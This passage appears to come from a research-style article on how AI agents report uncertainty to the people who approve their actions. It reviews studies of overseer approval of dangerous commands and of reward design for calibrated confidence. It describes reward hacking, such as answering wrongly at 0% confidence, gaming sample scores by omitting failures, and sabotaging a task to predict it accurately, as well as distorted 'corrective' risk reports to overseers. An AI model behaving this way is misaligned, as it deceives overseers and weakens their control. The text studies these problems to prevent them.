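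In interviews, participants described comparing the model's answers with each other. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". But one participant took differing answers to a question about the lightbulb as a sign that the model had wide knowledge.

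The logic puzzle shows how this kind of checking can fail. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Clarissa is therefore the one with an elder brother, but eight of the ten answers reproduced in the paper begin by naming Keira. Anyone who went with the majority would be wrong, as with the repeated errors Tan and colleagues measured.

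*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested how conflicting AI answers affected 252 people. Participants first guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three passages from an AI, each naming either Germany or the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct. Finally, they answered three questions about the content, including which country was right.

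People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's abilities 0.16 lower on the researchers' standardised scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23). They also scored 0.13 higher on the questions (0.07 to 0.20) after the researchers adjusted for differences such as how many of the passages were correct. Without that adjustment, average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed.

The next table covers people whose first guess differed from the answer in all or most of their passages. It shows how many of them switched to the AI's answer.

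| Passages | First guess wrong, AI right | First guess right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A dissenting passage made people less likely to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether the AI's majority answer was right or wrong. When all the passages were wrong, nearly everyone who had started with the right answer gave it up.

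Conflict between the passages improved comprehension among people who read two passages, but had no significant effect among those who read three. One possible reason is that three passages always produce a majority to follow, while two conflicting passages don't, so people have to read them. One participant who saw three passages felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

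Following the majority would be a serious mistake with sampled outcomes. If one of 20 sampled migrations destroys records, that 5% risk is reason enough to refuse, even if the other 19 succeed. Passages that answer a factual question are different. Only one country can have the most laureates, so each passage that names Germany counts against the United Kingdom. Neither study tested how people read samples of what an action might do, and Lee and colleagues used passages that they had edited to agree or conflict on a single question.

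### Marking an answer as uncertain

An AI can also give one answer and show how unsure it is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested where to put that information. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them answers from an AI, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before they decided. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different places:

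- A single score for the whole answer.
- A diagram of the argument, with a score for each step.
- Red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain of the word.

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. There was no sign that the extra agreement was mainly with correct answers. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers.

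The diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it followed links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people judged the answer's reliability from the diagram instead. That would be dangerous if an agent's diagram left out a mistaken assumption, because the evidence needed to correct the assumption might exist only outside the diagram.

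None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The model's uncertainty may have been a poor guide to its mistakes, since the researchers did not select answers for which the uncertainty was accurate. The groups also saw different measurements, because the shading was based on token probabilities while the other scores were written by the model. The study therefore can't show whether people reacted to the scores' position, source or appearance. It also did not include sampled outcomes.

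*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested uncertainty expressed in words in an experiment with 404 people. An AI began half of its medical answers with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Participants who saw these phrases agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no expressions of uncertainty. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

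General suspicion of the AI could not have produced this improvement. The AI was right on half of the questions, so agreeing 10 points less often with both right and wrong answers would have left accuracy unchanged. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to people relying less on the wrong answers. But "I'm not sure" doesn't indicate how large a risk is. An AI could say it about either a 1% or a 4% chance of losing the records, and those chances call for opposite decisions about the migration.

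An AI can also say why it is unsure. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people use an AI's advice about house prices when they know the source of its uncertainty. In the first, participants saw one source, either natural variation in prices or gaps in the AI's knowledge. In the second, they saw how much each source contributed.

Studies of numerical advice often measure how far people move from their own first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who guesses that a house will sell for $400,000, reads the AI's estimate of $500,000 and settles on $450,000 has moved halfway. How far they should move can depend on the source of the AI's uncertainty, even if the total amount is the same. If the AI has seen few houses like this one, a buyer who knows the street may have better information and should move less. If similar houses sell for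 widely varying prices, the buyer may have no better information than the AI. Like the buyer who knows the street, an overseer who knows what the "archived" column means may have information the AI lacks.

### Safe approvals and a dangerous command

People who approve an agent's actions also collect samples, because each approval shows them one outcome of trusting the agent. After 50 safe approvals, they have a sample of 50 outcomes with no failures.

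Anthropic tested how well overseers notice danger. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

Testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of the coding agent's permission prompts. The two groups differ, but testers late in a session refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than users refuse commands in general.

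The article announced that an automated check would replace permission prompts as the default for many customers, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that human review works badly. The check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having them review its decisions would have added little.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Actions that had serious consequences and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users choose the mode themselves, and their choice may depend on the work they are doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

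The testers saw no probabilities of harm and no sampled outcomes apart from the results of their own approvals. The study therefore measures how people respond to bare commands, and it can't show whether "4% chance of data loss" or a description of a lost database would have stopped more of them from approving.

### Why people miss the dangerous command

The lottery experiments suggest that the testers may have become less worried because they had seen only safe results, and people who learn about a risk from outcomes often give rare events too little weight in their choices. Becoming less worried is partly reasonable, since if every rate of dangerous commands seemed equally likely at the start, 50 safe prompts would lower the expected rate to 1 in 52.

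However, a low expected rate of dangerous commands can better explain why someone stops reading the prompts than why they would approve a clearly dangerous command after reading it. For an overseer with a real database, even a very low rate would justify reading. Suppose reading a prompt takes 10 seconds and always prevents a 49-hour loss if the command is dangerous. Reading then saves time on average if more than about 1 in 17,600 prompts is dangerous. Fifty safe prompts are far too few to show that the rate is lower.

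Overseers may also tire of answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. All of these reports describe damage, so they can't show how often review prevented it.

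Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. How closely people checked the requests depended partly on time pressure, their trust in the agent and the importance of the task. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so an agent should not treat them as evidence of a stable preference.

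But tiredness during a session can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. People also approved harmful actions in a much shorter experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions in about 15 minutes. Some approved each action, some answered only when the assistant was unsure, and some wrote rules beforehand. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 people, the written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

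Unlike fatigue, habit would not go away with rest. Someone who has clicked "approve" on hundreds of similar boxes may do it again without reading. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything automatically. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a way to ask for changes.

The artificial setting may have made testers more careful than usual, because they knew someone was evaluating them, or less careful, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they approved could hurt them. A lack of consequences would more easily explain a low rate throughout the session than a fall from 17% to 5%, unless testers gradually realised that their choices made no difference.

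Part of the fall might also come from differences between people. Testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so they may be overrepresented among those who met the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the command at random. Doing so would rule this out, and further changes could then help separate the other explanations:

| Possible cause of the fall | Change that should reduce it |
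|---|---|
| Safe results make danger seem too rare to matter | Do not show testers how their earlier approvals turned out |
| Fatigue | Give testers a rest before the dangerous prompt |
| Habit | Change how the prompt looks or how people approve it |
| Nothing at stake | Pay testers for each dangerous command they stop |

These tests would be imperfect, because a redesigned prompt might look like a warning and a bonus might make tired people try harder. The first change comes closest to separating the effects of experience and repetition, since both groups would answer the same number of prompts.

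### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

An overseer might approve 50 migrations without trouble before the agent discovers that each one carries a small risk of destroying records. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) studied a similar situation with lotteries. Participants chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some participants read a warning stating this chance before they began. Others read it after 50 rounds, with a note that the same chance had applied from the start.

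By the second half, both groups had read the same warning and completed 50 rounds. In the first, second and fourth studies, the researchers excluded the few people who had seen the $15 loss. In the third, any loss came only at the end. The table shows how often people chose the risky button in the second half.

| First 50 rounds | Warning at the start | Warning after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People chose and saw their own results (study 1) | 44% | about 63% |
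| People chose and saw the results of both buttons (study 2) | 53% | 80% |
| As in study 2, but any loss came at the end (study 3) | 46% | 71% |
| People watched results without choosing (study 4) | 77% | No significant difference |

The differences were significant at the usual 5% level in the second and third studies, but not in the first. Those two differences are hard to explain by what each group knew. In the second study, both groups had seen 50 results of 10 cents and 50 of 13 cents, and someone who updated by Bayes' theorem would reach the same conclusion regardless of the order of the information.

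Part of the difference came from inertia, because people who had spent 50 rounds choosing the risky button often kept choosing it after the warning. In the researchers' analysis, this inertia explained about 80% of the difference immediately after the late warning, but less than a fifth 25 rounds later. Over the whole second half, most of the difference came from people giving a late warning less weight.

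Taking the risk was not necessarily a mistake, because the risky button paid 11.5 cents on average and the safe one paid 10. The risky button was better on average if the chance of the loss was below about 0.2%, and the stated chance was 0.1%. For the migration with a 4% risk, however, continuing after a late warning would be a mistake.

The fourth study is especially relevant to an agent that shows sampled outcomes. When people only watched the first 50 results, the timing of the warning made no significant difference, and people who read it first still chose the risky button 77% of the time. This weakens the case for always putting a warning before a list of samples. Timing did matter when people made the choices themselves, so an agent has a stronger reason to state a risk before the overseer's first approval.

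Barron and colleagues also described both buttons fully to 50 other people, who saw no results before deciding. Only 28% of those who had to pick one button for all 100 rounds picked the risky one. Those who could divide the rounds gave the risky button 24% of them on average. Comparing these results with the fourth study suggests that seeing 50 safe samples can greatly weaken the effect of a stated risk. Of the studies here, this comparison comes closest to testing a stated probability alone against the same probability plus observed outcomes.

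However, these were separate studies that differed in other ways. People who saw only the description decided about all 100 rounds at once, while those in the fourth study chose round by round and learned the small gains by watching. No one received the samples without the stated probability, so an experiment with overseers would also need a group that does.

The same pattern has appeared outside experiments, in doctors' prescriptions. Barron and colleagues cite a study of cisapride, a stomach drug that was already widely used in the United States when it got a prominent safety warning there. After the warning, use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Unlike participants in the experiments, patients were not randomly assigned to have earlier experience, and repeat users may have had more reason to take the drug.

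### Describing the consequence at the approval step

An approval prompt may show a harmless-looking command whose danger comes from earlier steps. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the final request reveals the problem.

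*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four screens for presenting requests for approval. Eighty volunteers, 20 per screen, each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In one example, it stated that an attachment came from the full invoice rows and that approval would send it to an auditor.

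| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

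The unsafe approval rate with the consequence statement was less than half the rate with the short description. Most of that improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of the statement itself is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and treat it as exploratory.

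The statement also did not help with every kind of request. When the harm depended on a connection through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the statement or the log.

When harmful requests are rare enough, more cautious overseers lose more time by refusing harmless requests than they save by refusing harmful ones. Suppose the approval rates in the table hold, reading time is ignored, and approving a harmless request saves 1 hour while approving a harmful one loses 49. The consequence statement is then better than the short description only if more than about 1 request in 260 is harmful.

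The approval rates might not hold when harmful requests are rare, however, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Even with only a short description, they refused 45% of the harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks differed, so the rarity of dangerous commands may not explain the gap, but the experiment shows little about how people would use these screens after hundreds of harmless requests.

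No screen gave a probability of harm or a set of possible outcomes. The consequence statement described an effect that followed from known facts, such as where a file came from. An agent asking to run the migration does not know whether the migration will destroy the records. The agent could describe that outcome just as concretely, but unless it also gave the probability, the overseer might take the description for a prediction.

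A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, participants using the agent's existing display missed small but important errors. The researchers then tested three ways of summarising finished tasks with 12 participants, who found errors most often with a summary organised around the task's requirements and least often with a flowchart of the agent's process.

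The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. They measured the effects with Hedges' g, a difference in standard deviations corrected for small samples. People found errors faster (−0.65) but were not meaningfully more accurate (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). All three estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small. The study did not test stated probabilities or sampled outcomes.

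Across the studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A list of assumptions can reassure people in the same way, even though it includes only those the agent identified. If the agent lists five assumptions but omits how it interpreted the "archived" column, an overseer who checks those five may become more confident in a migration that will delete the closed accounts.

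## Training an AI to give accurate and useful reports

Language models acquire many of their habits through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can use the same process to improve reports of uncertainty by scoring a stated probability against what happened, scoring a set of sampled outcomes, or scoring what a reader concluded from the report. In each case, a poorly designed score can teach a model to give useless or misleading reports.

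### Rewarding an answer and its confidence

In training for reasoning tasks, a correct answer often earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 on average, whatever confidence the model expresses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence with each answer and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward:

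R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The expected reward is p² when the stated confidence is accurate, and it falls by the square of any error.

| Chance that the answer is right | Reward for stating that chance | Reward for claiming 100% | Reward for claiming 0% |
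|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 96% | 0.9216 | 0.9200 | 0 |

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, p. It also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because its expected reward, p², grows with p.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 37 percentage points, the same as if it had always claimed 100% confidence. With the new reward, it answered 62.1% correctly and had a calibration error of 3 points.

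The improvement only partly carried over to new questions. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 21 points, compared with 46 after training with the ordinary reward and 40 before training. A 21-point error would make the stated confidence useless to an overseer with a 2% decision threshold.

The researchers changed the reward and also told the model to reason about its uncertainty, but most of the benefit came from the reward. The model trained on the new reward without these instructions had an error of 9 points, compared with 34 points for the model trained on the ordinary reward with them.

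Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately without reinforcement learning. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to minimise the average Brier score across all confidence levels from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They proved that a model minimises this average by always writing the percentage nearest to the true probability. Across five data sets, training reduced a Llama model's average calibration error from 28 points to 11, but a Qwen model's only from 38 to 29. Rounding to the nearest level can also make a rare risk look like no risk. With 101 levels, a 0.4% risk becomes 0%, and with ten levels, which they also used, a 4% risk does too.

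### Rewards that a model can exploit by answering wrongly

A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. A reward for correct answers prevents it only if that reward is large enough compared with the calibration penalty.

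If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to get better calibration, the expected reward for an honest report becomes p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.12 on average by answering, but loses nothing by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence. If the developer replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, writing "Unknown" earns a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

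Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of the questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
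| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave up most often on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but made little difference on another, even for hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. A developer who tested the reward on only the second set would have thought it was safe.

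To prevent this kind of exploitation, the expected reward for an honest report must never fall as the chance of being right, p, rises. The single Brier penalty meets this condition because it makes the expected reward p², which always increases with p.

An agent that predicts the results of its own actions has even more ways to exploit its reward, because it can also affect those results. If it were rewarded only for calibration, it could write a migration script that stops at the first line and accurately report a 0% chance of success.

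### Giving more weight to strict overseers

Even a reward that a model can't exploit may do little to correct the errors that matter most for rare disasters. Reporting a 4% risk as 1% lowers the expected reward by only 0.03² = 0.0009, although it leads the overseer to approve a migration they should refuse.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) includes a derivation that helps explain why the drawback is so small. Suppose software accepts an answer whenever the stated confidence is at least a target t. An accepted answer scores 1 − t if right and −t if wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. Averaging this score over all targets from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

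For the migration, the answer is "this will work" and the overseer's target is 98%. Accepting the answer scores 0.02 if the migration works and −0.98 if it destroys records. These scores are the overseer's gain of 1 hour and loss of 49 hours, each divided by 50. But, as with the Brier score, the average gives only a twentieth of the weight to targets above 95%.

A developer can average over a different mix of targets. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived one such reward by weighting each target in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)) and leaving out the most extreme targets. If the cut-offs are 0.1% and 99.9%, targets above 95% get 29% of the total weight. Claiming 99% confidence when the true figure is 96% then lowers the expected reward by 0.0038, about four times as much as before. Tan and colleagues proved that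 rewards averaged over targets in this way give a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

Wu and colleagues first tried the more direct method of telling the model the target and rewarding it for answering only when its confidence was high enough. The model's refusals barely changed with the target. They got better results when the model stated its confidence and software compared it with the target. An agent trained this way could serve overseers with different thresholds without learning about each one.

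Tan and colleagues also studied rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This is the average reward over all confidence targets t if accepting a right answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), which is 49 for a 98% target. If a migration has a 96% chance of working, claiming 99% instead of 96% lowers the expected reward by 0.025, while claiming 93% lowers it by 0.008.

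This reward is still highest when the model honestly reports 96%, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating risks. The reward only affects which way a model tends to err when it can't learn to be perfectly calibrated. In the experiments, models trained with rewards like this were generally less overconfident. However, the model's accuracy on the easiest problems in one mathematics set was 33%, compared with 53% when it was trained for correctness alone.

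### Agents that learn to predict failure

These experiments trained models to judge single answers, but an agent's work can take dozens of steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen agent to state, at every step, the probability that it would eventually complete the task. The agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and made six attempts at each training task. The reward for each stated probability depended on whether that attempt succeeded.

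Training with four versions of the reward reduced calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12, without significantly changing how often the agent succeeded. But much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always wrote 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents.

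The agents did learn something beyond the average rate. When the first three steps of every attempt were pooled, the 10% with the highest confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 49% before training. Hathidara found that the agents had become better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks they would fail, but not detectably better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. In a second environment, a set of text adventure games, they did improve at this, but only in the early steps.

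If the same holds for migrations, an overseer could use the agent's confidence to decide whether to let the agent start one. That confidence would be weaker evidence about whether a migration already under way was going wrong.

In a separate test on recorded shopping tasks, Hathidara compared six ways of scoring confidence. All six, including one that penalised the absolute error, taught the agent about equally well to give successful attempts higher confidence than failed ones. The test measured only the order of the confidences, so it doesn't show that the six scores are equally good for overseers. With an absolute-error score, an agent that sees a 4% risk does best by reporting 0%, because its expected penalty is then 0.04, compared with 0.077 for reporting 4%.

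Rare disasters would also be harder to learn to predict than failures in ALFWorld, where the agent failed about 80% of its attempts. If a migration had a 4% risk of disaster, all six attempts would succeed 78% of the time, so a developer would need many more attempts or a collection of unusually dangerous test cases.

### Training a model to list several outcomes

A probability of success does not show an overseer what might go wrong. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give several different answers in one response, each with its own probability. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the probabilities.

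In one example, the model reads about a patient's symptoms and lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. If pneumonia is the only correct answer, the reward is 1 − (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.3²)/3, or about 0.75. Several diagnoses can count as correct in the data set, and each correct one the model lists adds to the reward.

On these medical cases, lists of three answers contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses. Three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer and a confidence level contained an average of 0.65, partly because the model often repeated an answer. Listing three answers together also took 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for the separate attempts. However, the first answer on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

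The probabilities were well calibrated on the medical cases but not on harder questions with missing information. Each of those questions had one right answer, which appeared in the set of three less than 30% of the time. The three probabilities should therefore usually have added up to much less than 100%, but the model tended to make them add up to 100%. An agent that does this could list three outcomes for a migration and leave no probability for a mistake it hasn't thought of, such as misreading the "archived" column.

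Another problem for overseers is that the reward depends on how likely an outcome is but doesn't depend on how much harm it would do. Suppose a list of three outcomes has one place left. Adding "customer orders lost" with an accurate probability of 1% increases the expected reward by about 0.007, while adding "completed after one retry" at 20% increases it by about 0.15. Training would therefore tend to make the AI leave rare disasters off the list. A developer could ask for harmful outcomes separately, or give extra reward for them in proportion to the harm.

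### Scoring random samples

The model chooses which outcomes to include in these lists. If an agent instead draws outcomes at random, its reward has to preserve the right amount of variation in those outcomes.

Suppose an agent draws one outcome before each migration and earns a reward of 1 if it matches what happens. When the true risk of failure is 4%, always drawing "completed" earns 0.96 on average. Drawing a failure 4% of the time earns only 0.96² + 0.04² ≈ 0.923, so training would remove failures from the samples.

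*SanSi* (2026) avoids this for a model that chooses among given options by subtracting the probability the model gave to the drawn option from the reward. If the agent draws failures only 1% of the time, each drawn failure earns 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 on average, and each drawn success earns 0.96 − 0.99 = −0.03. Training therefore makes failures more common until the agent draws them 4% of the time, when both rewards average zero. On average, this has the same effect as training on the Brier score.

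A developer might also score a whole set of draws by treating one failure in 20 as a forecast of 5% and calculating its Brier score. This is unsafe, because the score also penalises the luck of the draw. If the true risk is p and the agent draws m outcomes, each with a probability s of being a failure, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (s − p)² + s(1 − s)/m.

The first term comes from the unpredictability of the migration and the second from any error in the agent's rate. The third comes from random sampling, and the agent can reduce it by drawing fewer failures. Ferro's *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts* describes how the expected score depends on the number of draws in weather forecasting.

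If the agent samples failures at their true rate p, its expected Brier score with m draws is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/m), and lower scores are better. For a 4% risk and 20 draws, this is 0.0384 × 1.05 = 0.0403. Never showing a failure scores slightly better, at 0.0400. The agent gets its best expected score by sampling failures at a rate of (p − 1/(2m))/(1 − 1/m), which is 1.6% in this example. At that rate, 73% of overseers would see no failure in their 20 outcomes, compared with 44% under accurate sampling. With 20 draws, if the true risk is below 2.5%, the agent scores best by never showing a failure.

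The developer can fix this by subtracting k(m − k)/(m²(m − 1)) from the score of a set with k failures. The average of k(m − k) over random sets is m(m − 1)s(1 − s), so the average correction is s(1 − s)/m, which cancels the third term. The score is then best when s = p.

| What the agent does when the risk is 4% | Plain Brier score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Draws failures 4% of the time | 0.0403 | 0.0384 |
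| Draws failures 1.6% of the time | 0.0398 | 0.0390 |
| Never shows a failure | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Always shows exactly one failure in 20 | 0.0385 | 0.0360 |

Forecasters call scores like the corrected one "fair." *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* defines a fair score as one that rewards sets whose members behave as if they and the actual outcome came from the same distribution.

But an agent can exploit the correction, as the bottom row of the table shows. It gets a better corrected score by always including exactly one failure in its set than by sampling honestly. A set with one failure scores the same as a set with none if the migration works (0), and 0.90 instead of 1 if the migration destroys records. Showing one failure is therefore always at least as good as showing none, even if the risk is one in a million. An overseer who saw a failure in every set would refuse safe migrations.

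The corrected score therefore suits outcomes drawn independently by software that the agent doesn't control, while the plain score suits lists that the agent writes itself.

### Scoring sampled quantities

For a quantity such as the length of an outage, developers can score the samples with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the average distance between the samples and the actual value, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. A lower score is better, and subtracting the second term keeps training from pushing all the samples towards the same value.

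Small sets of samples cause the same problem here. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) notes that the uncorrected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives better scores to sets with too little spread. The fair version corrects this by averaging only over pairs of different samples, leaving out pairs of a sample with itself.

*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes how the fair version has its own flaw. If every sample but one matches the actual value, the last sample can be anything without changing the score. For example, if an outage lasts 60 minutes and 19 samples are exactly 60, the twentieth could be 600. The same flaw lets an agent add one failure without penalty. Weather researchers fix it with an "almost fair" score, a weighted average of the two versions.

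*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) uses the CRPS to train language models. The method scores a set of sampled predictions together, then credits each one by how much the score would worsen without it. For example, if four samples predict outages of 50, 52, 54 and 75 minutes and the outage lasts 62, the 75 is the furthest off. But leaving it out would worsen the plain CRPS from 5.9 to 9.1, because the other three are all too low, while leaving out the 50 would improve it to 5.2. The 75 gets credit for covering a possibility the other samples missed, whereas a reward for individual accuracy would discourage it.

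If an agent summarises its samples in words, a developer could use SelfReflect as the reward, but it would also reward a faithful summary of mistaken predictions.

### Rewarding what a reader learns

A report can be accurate and still leave its reader with the wrong idea. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore trained a model on the forecasts that a reader makes after reading its text:

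1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. They have the model, Llama 2 7B, write many paragraphs for each request. Another AI summarises these in a single paragraph, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared. Training on the summaries gives the model a basic ability to express doubt.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a new paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to answer the original question. The reader consists of two further models, one that finds the possible answers in the paragraph and one that gives each a probability.
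4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. A probability of 80% earns −0.22, and 20% earns −1.61.
5. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which limits how far it can exploit the simulated reader's quirks.

The model had trained only with simulated readers, but human readers also benefited. Their forecasts were better calibrated and at least about as accurate as those of people who read paragraphs from a model trained purely for factual accuracy. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement extended to science questions and biographies.

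Readers in the study were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. An overseer should use what they know, because they may know things that the agent doesn't. The readers also made forecasts, whereas the main problem in the lottery experiments was how people chose. To train for better choices, a developer could simulate an overseer who approves or refuses, and reward the agent according to the hours saved or lost.

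### Honest reports and corrective reports

Rewarding an AI for the accuracy of its reader's forecast encourages honest reports if the reader takes "4%" to mean 4%. But if the reader is biased, a false report may earn the highest reward.

The overseer who overweights small probabilities with γ = 0.7 treats a 1% risk as 3.8%. The agent would have to report 0.14% to make this overseer act as if the risk were 1%, and 1.1% to make them act as if it were 4%. The next table shows the average hours saved or lost with these corrective reports and with honest ones, both for this overseer and for a colleague who compares the reported risk directly with the 2% threshold.

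| True risk | Report | Overseer who overweights small risks | Colleague who applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | "1%" | Refuses: 0 | Approves: +0.5 |
| 1% | "0.14%" | Approves: +0.5 | Approves: +0.5 |
| 4% | "4%" | Refuses: 0 | Refuses: 0 |
| 4% | "1.1%" | Refuses: 0 | Approves: −1 |

The corrective report helps the first overseer approve the safe migration, but the same rule leads the colleague to approve the dangerous one.

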